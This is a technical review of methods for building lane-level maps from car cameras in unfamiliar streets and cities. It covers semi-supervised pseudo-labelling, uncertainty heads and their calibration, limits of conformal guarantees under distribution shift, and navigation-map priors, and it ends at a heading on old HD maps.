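Hubbertz and colleagues also removed the same numbers of samples at random, and this never raised accuracy. On the original nuScenes split, keeping 81% of the samples gave 59.5 mAP with random pruning and 61.6 with pruning by layout. But random pruning was better when few samples were left. On the original Argoverse 2 split, keeping 9.5% of the samples gave 57.2 mAP with random pruning and 45.7 with pruning by layout.

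Random pruning keeps a few frames from most streets, which helps a model that is tested on the same streets. Hubbertz and colleagues tried it only on the original splits, so its effect on new streets is unknown. A team can remove near-copies to balance its training set, but this probably won't improve accuracy much. Pruning doesn't save labelling work, because the frames must be labelled first.

### Using recordings without HD labels

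Semi-supervised training combines a small labelled set with a larger unlabelled one. The usual method is to have a model predict maps for the unlabelled drives and then train the next model on those predictions, called pseudo-labels. The predictions contain errors, which the next model may learn.

The semi-supervised method of Lilja and colleagues uses two copies of a model that labels grid cells. The "student" learns from the data, and the "teacher" has weights that are a running average of the student's. On an unlabelled drive, the teacher predicts a map from nearly unaltered images. The student is trained to produce the same map from images with altered colours and missing patches, with half of its top-down features deleted. Because roads don't move, the method also combines the teacher's predictions from frames up to 30 m away and keeps the most confident ones.

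On the near split of Argoverse 2, with labels for 10% of the drives, this raised accuracy from 10.6 to 36.8 mIoU, within 3.5 points of a model trained with all the labels. Without the unlabelled drives, replacing the image encoder with DINOv2, a much larger pre-trained network, gave only 17.3. The gains were smaller on nuScenes, where accuracy with 2.5% of the labels rose from 5.6 to 15.5, compared with 7.5 to about 29 on Argoverse 2.

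Tsuchiya, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *PseudoMapLabeler*, apply a similar idea to models that output lines. A teacher trained on the labelled drives first maps each unlabelled 20-second drive. The software then estimates how reliable each half-metre cell is:

confidence = (0.4 + sum of detection scores) / (2 + number of frames in which the cell was in range).

The constants make the estimate cautious when there are few observations. If a cell was in range for ten frames and the teacher detected a divider there in eight of them, each time with a score of 0.7, the confidence is (0.4 + 5.6) / 12 = 0.5. The software keeps the most reliable 30% of line points and gives them to the teacher as a rough map for a second round of predictions. The student trains on these new predictions and then on the true labels.

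On the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes, with 16.5% of the drives labelled, accuracy rose from 21.5 to 27.6 mAP. Tsuchiya and colleagues chose the 30% setting by checking the pseudo-labels against the true maps of the "unlabelled" drives, which a team with a real unlabelled set couldn't do. Nearby settings gave similar pseudo-labels, so choosing it this way probably matters little.

MapGCLR takes pairs of drives past the same place and, without using pseudo-labels, trains the network to produce similar top-down features for the same patch of ground and different features for other patches. The network then learns from the labelled drives to turn those features into lines. With 10% of the data labelled, this raised accuracy from 22.0 to 27.3 mAP. Doubling the labels from 10% to 20% would have added 9.0 points, compared with 5.3 from this method. At the other label shares, the method gave 29%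 to 64% of the gain from doubling. These gains are smaller than Merkert and colleagues suggest when they describe the benefit at low label counts as almost as good as doubling the labels.

The method was tested on a custom split of Argoverse 2. If two drives overlap each other but no other drives, the split treats both as non-overlapping, so one could be in the training set and the other in the validation set. The method also requires the drives' precise positions relative to each other, which some of the largest driving datasets don't provide.

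### Replacing HD labels altogether

Two other methods train without any HD labels. *PseudoMapTrainer* (Löwens, Funke and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing network that identifies road, kerbs and markings in ordinary images. It reconstructs the road surface from many small flat discs, adjusts the discs until they match the images, and traces lines on the resulting top-down picture. Parked cars and limited views leave gaps, so the training loss excludes areas the cameras didn't see. A single drive covered 40% of the map area on average, and combining several drives raised this to 65.5%.

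MapTRv2 trained on the pseudo-labels scored 13.2 mAP on the near split of nuScenes, compared with 25.4 when trained on HD labels. Dividers were the worst class, at 4.1 compared with 19.5, because small errors in camera position can erase thin markings from the reconstruction. Löwens and colleagues also pre-trained a model on the pseudo-labels before training it on true maps, which helped most when there were few true maps.

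*MapRF* (Lyu, Monninger and colleagues, 2025) replaces the HD map with lines marked in the images. Projecting those lines onto flat ground gives rough initial labels. A neural radiance field, a network that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from several views, then corrects the labels' positions, and the mapping model trains on the result. Repeating this three times gave 16.0 mAP on the near split of nuScenes, compared with 23.2 for the same model with HD labels. On the original Argoverse 2 split, the scores were 50.8 and 68.2.

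Lyu and colleagues made the image labels by projecting the true HD map into the images, so the labels were better than a team could expect in practice. Human annotators would miss some lines and place others slightly wrong. The experiment also shows that pseudo-labels can make a model worse. When the model retrained on its own predictions without the 3D correction, its Argoverse 2 score for 3D maps fell from 40.9 to 38.7.

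| Method | What supplements or replaces HD labels | Test | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilja and colleagues | teacher's predictions | Argoverse 2 near, 10% of labels | 36.8 mIoU | 10.6 with those labels alone |
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | filtered predictions | nuScenes StreamMapNet, 16.5% of labels | 27.6 mAP | 21.5 with those labels alone |
| Merkert and colleagues | repeated drives past a place | own Argoverse 2 split, 10% of labels | 27.3 mAP | 22.0 with those labels alone |
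| Löwens and colleagues | reconstructed road surface | nuScenes near, no HD labels | 13.2 mAP | 25.4 with all HD labels |
| Lyu and colleagues | lines marked in images | nuScenes near, no HD labels | 16.0 mAP | 23.2 with all HD labels |

### Adapting a model to a new city

Most of these experiments hide the labels of some drives in cities where the model still has others, but a developer entering a new city has no labels there. Lilja and colleagues tested this case by training on all the labels from some cities and adding unlabelled drives from another, kept away from the test streets. In the Pittsburgh test mentioned earlier, this nearly closed the gap to a model trained with local labels. For a model trained on Boston labels and tested in Singapore, adding 100 unlabelled Singapore drives raised accuracy from 11.1 to 17.0 mIoU, still far below what training with Singapore labels achieved.

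The two cases differ in how well the teacher's training data cover the new city's road markings. A teacher trained in other American cities has learned the markings used in Pittsburgh. A teacher trained only in Boston may label Singapore's yellow parking lines as lane dividers, and a student trained on those pseudo-labels would then learn the same mistake. Tsuchiya and colleagues warn that their teacher may be too inaccurate when the new data differ greatly from the old, and they haven't tested their method across regions.

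*HierDAMap* tries to reduce this problem by using a general-purpose image model to label objects and surfaces in the camera images from both cities. It also builds mixed training scenes that combine image regions from the labelled city and the new one, with a top-down map assembled to match. The paper reports better results than earlier adaptation methods for Boston and Singapore. A general image model can recognise a painted line in either city, but recognising the line isn't enough to determine what it means under local rules.

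Lilja and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising as they added unlabelled drives from the new city. None of the studies described here plots accuracy against the number of training cities. The closest evidence is the low score of the Argoverse 2 fold that trains on only two cities, but that fold also has different test cities. A proper test would keep the test city and the number of labelled frames fixed, and draw the frames from one, two, four or more cities.

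### Crowd-sourced images

Public images cover far more places than any driving dataset with HD maps. *Map It Anywhere (MIA)* (Ho, Zou and colleagues, 2024) pairs volunteers' street photographs from Mapillary with maps drawn from OpenStreetMap. The dataset has 1.2 million pairs from six US cities and 17 camera models, and covers 470 km², compared with 5.6 km² for nuScenes by a similar count. A model trained on it did 35% better in places it hadn't seen than models trained on existing driving datasets.

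The model predicts roads, parking areas, pavements, crossings, buildings and terrain, but not lane dividers. The OpenStreetMap data also often lack exact road widths and pavement positions, so the software has to estimate them. Such data could help pre-train an image encoder on varied streets, but it would still need HD labels to learn where the lanes are. Ho and colleagues collected about 1,100 test images from rural Alaska, Nevada and Australia, and conclude that much work remains before models can predict maps of such places reliably. Their software can collect images from other countries, but the main dataset is entirely American, so it doesn't show what training on several countries would add.

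### What to label next

A team entering a new city can label more of its home city, label part of the new city, or record the new city without labels. No study above compares the three at equal cost. In every case, the team needs a small labelled test area in the new city to tell whether the added training data helped.

Training on unlabelled drives is a sensible first step if the new city has similar markings and the same driving side, and the cars use the same cameras. Suppose a model scores 50 mAP on unseen streets in its home city and 40 in the new city. If unlabelled drives raise the second score to 48, more labels in the new city would mostly address problems the model also has at home. If the score only reaches 42, the model probably misreads something local, and the team should label streets that show it. If the markings or driving side differ, as between Boston and Singapore, it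 makes sense to budget for local labels from the start.

Labelling more of the home city is worthwhile when the model performs poorly even on new streets there. The team should then choose districts and junction types that the training set lacks, and spread the labels over many short stretches of road. Labelling more frames from streets already in the training set is the least useful option.

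## Using uncertainty estimates to rely less on the training scenes

A mapping model can predict both the position of each point on its map and how far off that position may be. Developers can use this error estimate inside the network to reduce the influence of unreliable features, which may make the map more accurate. They can also use it in the car to warn the driving software that part of the map may be wrong. A model can do one of these well and the other badly. Most of the published evidence concerns accuracy, and very little of it shows whether the warnings work in places that the training data didn't cover.

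### An output layer that predicts its own error

*Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds an uncertainty head to MapTR, MapTRv2 and StreamMapNet. An ordinary output layer gives the x and y positions of each point. The uncertainty head adds a scale, σ, for each direction. The position and σ describe a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Under this distribution, the chance that an error exceeds a distance d is e^(−d/σ). With σ = 0.3 m, there is a 37% chance of an error above 0.3 m and a 10% chance of one above 0.7 m.

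Nobody has to label the uncertainty. The network learns it from a change to the training loss, which for each coordinate of each point becomes:

loss = log(2σ) + |error| / σ

The loss penalizes errors more heavily when σ is small, but it also includes a term that grows with σ. If a point is 0.2 m off, the loss is 0.08 with σ = 0.2 m, 1.70 with σ = 0.05 m and 0.89 with σ = 1 m. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Since the network must predict σ without access to the error, it learns the typical error for points that look similar in the training data.

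This is the negative logarithm of the Laplace distribution, so researchers call it the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. Gu and colleagues also tried the bell curve, but training was less stable and average precision was about 3–5% lower.

The resulting estimates look sensible on nuScenes. Gu and colleagues found that σ rises where parked cars hide the road and, for most models, with distance from the car. For pedestrian crossings it also rises at night. StreamMapNet's estimates change less with distance, probably because it keeps information from earlier frames that showed the same ground more clearly. Forecasting models often predict other road users' paths better when given σ, although *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that earlier ways of supplying it generally worsened the predictions of one such model, DenseTNT.

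This head wrongly treats the errors of neighbouring points as independent. If σ is 0.3 m, the chance that one point is at least 0.8 m off is about 7%, so the chance that all 20 points of a lane divider are that far off would be practically zero. But a model that misjudges distance can easily shift a whole line. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) addresses this with a covariance, which describes how the errors of different points vary together. *MapDiffusion* (2025) instead generates several possible maps from the same images and measures how much they differ. They differ most where the scene is ambiguous, for example where something blocks the view.

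### How UIGenMap works

UIGenMap, the model in *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction*, uses uncertainty mainly to make the map better. It adds a branch that finds map elements directly in the camera images, before the projection to the top-down grid. Its designers argue that this projection loses detail, and that the structure visible in the images can make up for it on unfamiliar streets. The full model works as follows:

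1. The perspective-view branch draws dividers, boundaries and crossings as points in each camera image. It trains in advance on labels made by projecting the HD map into the images. It has its own uncertainty head, so each image point comes with a σ.
2. The software keeps elements with a class score above 0.4 and projects their points to the ground, which it assumes to be flat.
3. Each projected point becomes a feature vector that encodes its position and σ. The network multiplies this vector by a weight that is larger for more certain points:

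   weight of point i = exp( (1/σᵢ) / (sum of 1/σ over all points of the element) )

4. The top-down grid and the map queries both read these vectors through attention, which injects the image evidence into the main model.
5. The decoder then reads the grid with partly random attention weights. For each weight, it predicts a mean μ and a spread s, then draws the value μ + s × ε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve.
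6. A final uncertainty head outputs each map point with its σ.

The weighting in step 3 is mild. If one point in a 20-point element has a σ one quarter that of the others, its weight is 1.19 and the others each have a weight of 1.04, so the most certain point counts only 14% more.

The paper presents the random attention weights in step 5 as a way to adapt to unfamiliar scenes. The random weights may also work like data augmentation, because the noise they add during training makes it harder for the network to depend on one exact combination of features.

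The extra branch is slow to run. The full UIGenMap model processes 8.2 frames per second on an RTX A40 graphics card, compared with 13.3 for StreamMapNet. A faster version, which runs at 12.2 frames per second, replaces the perspective-view branch in the car with a set of learned vectors. These vectors are trained to imitate the branch's output, a technique called distillation.

### Accuracy on new streets and in new cities

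The paper compares UIGenMap with seven earlier models on the StreamMapNet split and on fold A of the city split. These are the validation scores in mAP, all with a ResNet50 image encoder:

| Model | nuScenes, new streets | nuScenes, new districts | Argoverse 2, new streets | Argoverse 2, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 18.0 | not reported | 36.1 | not reported |
| MapTR | 20.9 | 15.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 |
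| MapQR | 24.7 | 17.2 | 57.5 | 38.9 |
| MGMap | 24.8 | 17.8 | not reported | not reported |
| GeMap | 27.3 | 18.6 | 56.6 | 38.7 |
| MapTRv2 | 28.9 | 21.8 | 56.9 | 40.5 |
| StreamMapNet | 34.1 | 19.3 | 58.3 | 42.3 |
| UIGenMap, fast version | 39.3 | 22.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| UIGenMap | 39.8 | 23.6 | 60.4 | 44.8 |

For new Argoverse 2 cities, the paper's text gives UIGenMap's score as 43.4, but its table gives 44.8. The table must be right, because the three class scores average 44.8.

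UIGenMap has the highest score in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. The paper reports a gain of 4.3 points over StreamMapNet in new nuScenes districts. MapTRv2 is a stronger baseline there. UIGenMap leads it by only 1.8 points overall and trails it on road boundaries, 26.1 to 27.9. The comparison also leaves out MapTracker, whose published scores on new streets are higher than UIGenMap's on both datasets. Training schedules may differ, but a model can evidently reach such scores without UIGenMap's uncertainty design.

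If UIGenMap really relied less on its training scenes, its advantage should be larger in new places than on familiar streets. The paper also tested it on the original splits, which makes this comparison possible. These are its gains over StreamMapNet in points:

| Dataset | Original split | New streets | New districts or cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

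UIGenMap improves on StreamMapNet by almost as much on the original split as in new places. On nuScenes, StreamMapNet's score drops by 26.3 points from the original split to new streets and UIGenMap's by 25.0, so only about 1.3 points of UIGenMap's 5.7-point gain on new streets are specific to them. In new districts, both models' scores drop by about 41 points.

A gain of 4 points is proportionally larger when the starting score is low. Relative to StreamMapNet's score, UIGenMap's gain is 7% on the original nuScenes split, 17% on new streets and 22% in new districts, which is a fair reason to prefer it in a new district. But its accuracy drops nearly as much as StreamMapNet's from familiar to new places, so the results are stronger evidence that UIGenMap is a better mapping model than that it is less place-dependent.

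### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

UIGenMap adds uncertainty and a perspective-view branch together. To separate their effects, its designers trained versions with some parts missing. The versions below also differ in whether the main model starts with the image encoder that the perspective-view branch had already trained. All scores are for new nuScenes streets:

| Features from perspective-view branch | Uncertainty in main decoder | Pre-trained image encoder | mAP |
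|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 34.1 |
| no | yes | no | 37.1 |
| yes | no | no | 37.4 |
| yes | yes | no | 38.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 38.5 |
| yes | no | yes | 39.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 39.8 |

Uncertainty in the main decoder adds 3.0 points by itself, 1.3 points to a version that already has the perspective-view features, and 0.3 points to one that also has the pre-trained encoder. The last gain could easily be due to chance.

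The version that scores 39.5 still seems to have an uncertainty head in its perspective-view branch. In other tests, weighting the image points by their certainty, instead of only giving the network σ as an input, raised the score from 39.3 to 39.8. Removing the uncertainty loss from the fast version lowered its score from 39.3 to 38.1. The uncertainty design probably adds one or two points once the rest of the model is in place, though the tests don't fully isolate its effect.

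UIGenMap tests the two parts of the decoder separately. The uncertainty head added 2.2 points to the basic model's score, and the random attention weights added 0.9. The head helps even though nothing in the car uses its output. Perhaps learning to predict its own error gives the network a useful extra training signal.

The fast version replaces the perspective-view branch with vectors that, according to the published formula, don't depend on the current images. The vectors therefore contain no information about where a line appears in front of the car, yet accuracy drops by only half a point. If the formula is complete, this suggests that most of this branch's benefit also comes from training the rest of the model alongside it. A team could then use the branch only during training and leave it out of the car, much as MapTRv2 does with its extra training signals.

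These small differences are also slightly inflated, because the designers appear to have chosen the uncertainty weight, class-score threshold and distillation weight using scores from the same streets. The five uncertainty weights they tried gave 38.1 to 39.3 mAP.

### When an uncertainty head makes the map worse

Zheng and colleagues found the opposite effect on new nuScenes streets. They added Gu and colleagues' uncertainty head to three older models and to their own model, MapLightning, and trained all four on the near split. Gu and colleagues had compared the older models with and without the head on the original validation set.

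| Model | Original validation set, without → with head | Near split, without → with head |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 44.9 → 45.3 | 19.0 → 12.2 |
| MapTRv2 | 55.4 → 55.9 | 26.7 → 18.0 |
| StreamMapNet | 77.9 → 70.4 | 26.1 → 10.9 |
| MapLightning | not tested | 35.3 → 32.4 |

On the near split, the head lowered MapTR's score by 6.8 points, MapTRv2's by 8.7 and StreamMapNet's by 15.2, but MapLightning's by only 2.9. Scores for crossings fell most. For example, MapTRv2's crossing score fell from 26.5 to 9.7, while its boundary score fell from 32.6 to 28.3.

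StreamMapNet had already lost 7.5 points in the earlier test, although Gu and colleagues say their method does not degrade mapping. StreamMapNet's score of 77.9 is also a poor reference point, because they trained the model on the StreamMapNet split but tested it on the original validation set. It had therefore probably trained on some of the recordings used to test it.

Part of the three older models' losses on the near split may be due to different training settings, because their scores without the head probably come from Lilja and colleagues' training runs. Zheng and colleagues' tests with smaller image encoders should be a better comparison, because Lilja and colleagues published no MapTRv2 runs with those encoders. The head lowered MapTRv2's score by 6.0 points and MapLightning's by 2.7 with the ResNet-18 encoder, and by 3.7 and 3.1 with MobileNetV3-Large. The head lowered accuracy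 in every case, but MapLightning's advantage is less clear than in the main results.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is the NLL loss, which can give badly predicted points too little influence on training. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) describes this problem for neural networks in general. If a network fits some data points badly at first, it learns a large σ for them. This shrinks their share of the loss, so training improves those predictions less and can settle on a poor solution.

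The arithmetic is simple for the Laplace loss. Training moves each predicted point in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as the point moves. For |error| / σ, the gradient has size 1/σ. If σ has reached its best value, which equals the error, then:

- a point that is 0.2 m off has a gradient of 1/0.2 = 5
- a point that is 4 m off has a gradient of 1/4 = 0.25

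The point with the large error therefore gets a twentieth of the correction that the nearly correct point gets, whereas under the ordinary loss both would get the same correction.

This may explain why the head helped UIGenMap and hurt the other models. Gu and colleagues replaced the ordinary point loss with the NLL loss and, for MapTR and MapTRv2, cut the weight from 5 to 0.03 to keep training stable. UIGenMap keeps the ordinary loss at a weight of 50 and adds the NLL loss at 0.05. The table below shows gradients estimated from these weights, assuming that the losses use coordinates scaled from 0 to 1 over the 60 m length of the map and average over points in the same way, and that σ is at its best value.

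| Training loss | Gradient for a 0.2 m error | Gradient for a 4 m error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of MapTR and MapTRv2 | 5 | 5 |
| NLL loss alone, as in Gu and colleagues | 9 | 0.45 |
| Both losses, as in UIGenMap | 65 | 51 |

With the NLL loss alone, the large error gets about a tenth of the correction it would get from the ordinary loss. With UIGenMap's combination, it still gets about four fifths as much correction as the small error. This explanation is inferred from the published settings, and nobody has tested it. The two experiments also used different splits.

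The explanation also doesn't account for why MapTR and MapTRv2 did not lose accuracy on the original split. The near split has new test streets, but its training streets should be no harder to fit than those of the original split. If the NLL loss simply made training worse, accuracy should have fallen on both splits. The loss may instead concentrate training on streets the model already fits well, which would do little harm when the model is tested on those same streets but much more when the test streets are new.

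A team could settle this by training MapTRv2 on the near split with the ordinary loss, with the NLL loss alone, and with both. A fourth version could use β-NLL, the remedy from *On the Pitfalls*, which multiplies each sample's loss by a power of its predicted variance. This restores some of the influence that samples with a large σ lose. Until someone runs this comparison, a team that wants an uncertainty head should keep the ordinary loss and check the map's accuracy on new streets before and after adding the head.

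### Checking the estimates in a new place

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors occur as often as it predicts. For the Laplace head, 90% of errors should be smaller than 2.3σ, and a team can check this by counting how many are. If 90% fall within that range in the training area but only 65% do in a new city, the model is overconfident there.

Even if a model's σ values are all half as large as they should be, they can still rank the lines correctly, with the largest values on the worst lines. Doubling every σ would then correct their size. But if σ is no larger for the wrong lines than for the right ones, no correction factor will make it useful as a warning.

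Applying these checks to a map takes care because each predicted point must first be matched to a true point. For this reason, Gu and colleagues leave the calibration of map positions to future work and report only that MapTR's class probabilities (whether a line is a divider, boundary or crossing) are well calibrated. A practical solution is to pair each predicted line with the true line that fits it best and measure the sideways distance between them. Errors along the length of a straight divider shouldn't count, because sliding a point in that direction doesn't change the map.

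Neither the UIGenMap paper nor Zheng and colleagues measure calibration on new streets. Both show maps with larger circles or ellipses around uncertain points, and *Uncertainty Matters* shows a line whose predicted uncertainty grows with its error. These examples show that the estimates can work, but not how often they do.

The σ that the Laplace head predicts may be too small in unfamiliar places. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data (such as when a parked car hides a kerb), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge (such as when a road marking never appeared in training). The Laplace head learns from errors on training streets, which are small if the model has memorised those streets. The loss does not train it to increase σ when the whole street is unfamiliar. A model trained in Boston might draw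 one of Singapore's yellow parking lines as a lane divider with a very small σ, because the line is bright and close to the car.

### What the studies of grid-cell models found

The broadest comparison of uncertainty methods comes from Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*. They studied models that label grid cells, using nuScenes, another driving dataset called Lyft, and the CARLA simulator. They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty:

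- Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.
- Energy computes a similar score from the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities.
- An ensemble trains several copies of the model from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. Yu and colleagues used three copies.
- Dropout runs one model ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary.
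- An evidential network predicts how much evidence it has for each class. With C classes, its epistemic uncertainty is C / (total evidence + C). For two classes, this gives 1 with no evidence and 0.1 with 18 units of evidence.

To measure calibration, Yu and colleagues grouped cells by the model's confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct cells. With the LSS model, the average gap for road cells on nuScenes was 4.5 percentage points using entropy and 1.6 using the ensemble. The ensemble took three times as long to train and almost three times as long to run.

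These figures come from the original nuScenes validation set, so they show only that an ensemble can be well calibrated on familiar streets. In a new city, its members may all make the same mistake because they trained on the same data. For example, three copies of the Boston model could all mistake the yellow line for a divider, and the ensemble would then report low uncertainty despite being wrong.

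Even on familiar streets, the uncertainty estimates didn't identify wrong cells very precisely. In the same test with entropy, a wrong road cell received a higher uncertainty than a correct one 87% of the time, but correct cells are so much more common that many of the most uncertain cells were correct. Averaged over all alarm thresholds, only about a third of the cells flagged as uncertain were wrong. A car that slowed down for every flagged cell would often slow down unnecessarily.

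Yu and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty could reveal objects absent from training. They removed motorcycles from the nuScenes training data and checked whether the model was more uncertain about motorcycle cells than about familiar ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the two models in the main comparison, the ensembles were right between 39% and 54% of the time, at best only slightly better than guessing.

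Training on examples of unfamiliar objects helped a great deal. When Yu and colleagues used bicycles as the examples, an improved evidential model ranked motorcycle cells correctly 93% of the time, and the share of flagged cells that were truly unfamiliar rose from less than 0.1% to about 34%. That share was about 22% when the unfamiliar objects were barriers and the training examples, such as traffic cones, were less similar to them. An alarm trained this way seems to work best on unfamiliar objects that resemble its training examples. A mapping team could try the same approach using images from another city as examples of unfamiliar places, but it should then test the alarm in a third city.

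The alarms also became less reliable when the images got worse. In tests with severe loss of camera frames, the improved evidential model ranked motorcycle cells correctly 56% of the time, compared with 93% on clean images. That experiment used CVT instead of LSS.

All these tests use unfamiliar objects or damaged images. The simulator tests cover several towns, but the training data included the same towns. The study therefore does not directly measure how uncertainty behaves on new streets.

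### Why conformal guarantees don't carry over to a new city

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate, even if the model is inaccurate or its uncertainty is poorly calibrated. The method requires calibration examples that the model didn't train on, and these must resemble the situations in which the car will use the result.

For a map, it could work as follows:

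1. Choose 199 labelled streets in the home city that the training drives never covered.
2. On each street, record the largest error among the lines the model drew.
3. Sort the 199 errors from smallest to largest and take the 180th. Suppose it is 2.4 m.
4. On any further street in the home city, add a margin of 2.4 m around every predicted line.

If the next street is another draw from the same mix of streets, its largest error will be within that margin with a probability of at least 90%. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 180 is 180/200, or 90%.

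The argument works only if the calibration streets and the new street are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the statistics. *SafePath* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to route choice, states this condition. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), which combines conformal prediction with an ensemble, makes the stronger assumption that all examples are independent and come from the same distribution.

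A street in a new city isn't exchangeable with streets at home. Its error is more likely to be near the top of the ranking, and the calibration data doesn't show how much more likely. Suppose every error in the new city is twice as large as on a comparable street at home. The 2.4 m margin then covers a street only if the error on its home counterpart is 1.2 m or less. If 60% of home streets have errors that small, the margin covers 60% of streets in the new city, while the calculation still gives 90%.

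Using thousands of frames from a few streets would create a similar problem even in the training area, because neighbouring frames have nearly the same errors. A team should therefore measure sample size in streets or districts, not frames.

The remedy for a new city is to calibrate on labelled streets there that nobody has used for training or tuning. A 90% margin needs at least 9 streets and a 99% margin at least 99, but margins from such small samples can be very wide. If the model's σ ranks errors well, the team can divide each error by σ before sorting. This gives a correction factor for σ, which makes margins narrower for easy lines than for hard ones.

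Even local calibration guarantees less than it may seem to. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected and all the streets it might test. The rate could be 97% on straight roads and 60% at large junctions. It could also be lower overall because of an unlucky choice of calibration streets. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives a correction for that last problem. For N independent examples and an accepted risk β of an unlucky set, it raises the percentile used for the margin by:

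√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

With 200 streets, a team that wants to be 95% sure of covering 90% of cases would have to use the 98.7th percentile instead of the 90th. With 1,000 streets, it could use the 93.9th.

The guarantee also leaves out every line the model failed to draw, because a missing line has no error to record. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same limitation in conformal methods for object detection, where guarantees for matched detections ignore missed objects. One solution it describes is to calibrate the confidence threshold so that the model reports enough objects to keep the miss rate below a target. For a map, this would mean accepting more false lines to reduce the number of missing ones. Even the lowest threshold may not reach the target, since a model that never proposes a line for a faded divider will miss it at any threshold. A team should therefore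 measure the share of missing lines in the new city separately from the errors in the lines the model draws.

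## Adding navigation maps, old maps and satellite images

In a new city, a car can supplement its cameras with street data from a standard-definition (SD) map such as OpenStreetMap, aerial photographs of the lanes, and possibly an HD map made a few years ago. Map information given to a model alongside its live images is called a prior. On new streets, SD maps have improved accuracy mainly at long range. Satellite images have helped more, both near the car and far from it, but they require the car's position to within about half a metre.

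A prior can help because it describes the new place, whereas the network learned about roads from its training streets. It also covers parts of the road that the cameras capture poorly. If a forward camera is 1.5 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a metre of road fills about 14 rows of the image at 10 m ahead but less than one at 50 m. In an aerial photograph with 15 cm pixels, a metre of road is about seven pixels long, however far it is from the car.

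However, the network learns how to use the prior from the training streets. It may only memorize which lane map goes with each prior, which doesn't help in a new place.

### How a prior enters the network

An SD map can be added as an image or as a set of lines. P-MapNet (2024) draws the roads on the top-down grid and passes the result through a small image network. SMERF (2024) turns each road line into a token, a vector that encodes the line's course and its road type, one of seven. A transformer then relates the tokens to each other.

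P-MapNet adds an attention layer to the decoder so that each map query can draw on the prior's features wherever they are. If the model instead combined these features with the camera features cell by cell, an SD road that is 3 m out of place would end up in the wrong cells.

The lines in an old HD map have the same form as the model's output, so some queries can start from those lines and the network only has to correct them. A second image encoder turns a satellite image into a top-down grid, which the model merges with the grid from the cameras.

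### SD maps help mostly at long range

Earlier models used only the roads in OpenStreetMap and a few of their attributes. Immel, Pauls and colleagues (2025), in *SDTagNet*, set out to use everything, including buildings, traffic lights, turn restrictions and the text tags that volunteers attach, such as "lanes: 2" or "oneway: yes". Their model, SDTagNet, adds the following steps to MapTRv2:

1. A small language model turns the tags of each map element into a vector of 144 numbers.
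2. The software places ten points along each line and makes a token for every point. The token contains the point's position, the tag vector and an identifier shared by all points of the same element.
3. A transformer relates the tokens to each other.
4. The map queries read the tokens through an extra attention layer in the decoder.

The language model was trained from scratch on tags from OpenStreetMap. It learned to produce similar vectors for sets of tags that differ only in details like street names or catalogue numbers, and different vectors for "lanes: 2" and "lanes: 3". Without the shared identifiers in step 2, accuracy on Argoverse 2 at close range fell from 48.1 to 45.0 mAP.

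Immel and colleagues also built the map encoders of P-MapNet and SMERF into MapTRv2, gave them as much of the OpenStreetMap data as they could handle, and trained every version on the near split:

| Model | Argoverse 2, 60 × 30 m | Argoverse 2, 120 × 60 m | nuScenes, 60 × 30 m | nuScenes, 120 × 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2, no prior | 46.5 | 13.0 | 22.9 | 3.9 |
| with P-MapNet's encoder | 47.0 | 15.7 | 23.0 | 3.8 |
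| with SMERF's encoder | 45.9 | 14.2 | 23.4 | 5.9 |
| SDTagNet | 48.1 | 18.9 | 23.3 | 8.0 |

MapTRv2 scores lower here than in other tests on the near split because these scores average five classes, with dashed and solid dividers counted separately and lane centre lines included.

At close range, the SD map made little difference. SDTagNet's gain of 1.6 points on Argoverse 2 depends on settings chosen on the same test streets. With the language model frozen during the main training, the score was 45.6, lower than without any prior. On nuScenes, the score for dashed dividers rose from 12.5 to 19.3, but the score for crossings fell from 21.6 to 15.6. Immel and colleagues attribute the larger close-range gains in earlier papers to overlapping training and test streets and, for P-MapNet, to weaker base models.

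The long-range gains are clearer. SDTagNet added 5.9 points on Argoverse 2 and doubled the score on nuScenes to 8.0 mAP, which is still far too low to be useful in a car. NavMapFusion, another model that uses SD maps, also gains more at long range. On the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes, it scores 1.5 points higher than StreamMapNet at close range and 4.2 points higher at long range.

SD maps can also cause errors. SDTagNet uses the tags to recognise one-way streets that the other two encoders miss, but it sometimes predicts the wrong direction of travel. OpenStreetMap stores the direction in the order of a line's points, and SDTagNet's identifiers don't record that order. OpenStreetMap can also differ from the reference map. The nuScenes HD map leaves out a tunnel and several service roads that OpenStreetMap includes, so a model trained on both learns not to draw some of the roads in its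 prior.

The level of detail in OpenStreetMap depends on local volunteers. If 90% of the roads in the training cities have a lane count and only 20% in the new city do, then on most of the new city's roads the model lacks information it learned to rely on. A team can compare these percentages before collecting any images in the new city.

### Old HD maps

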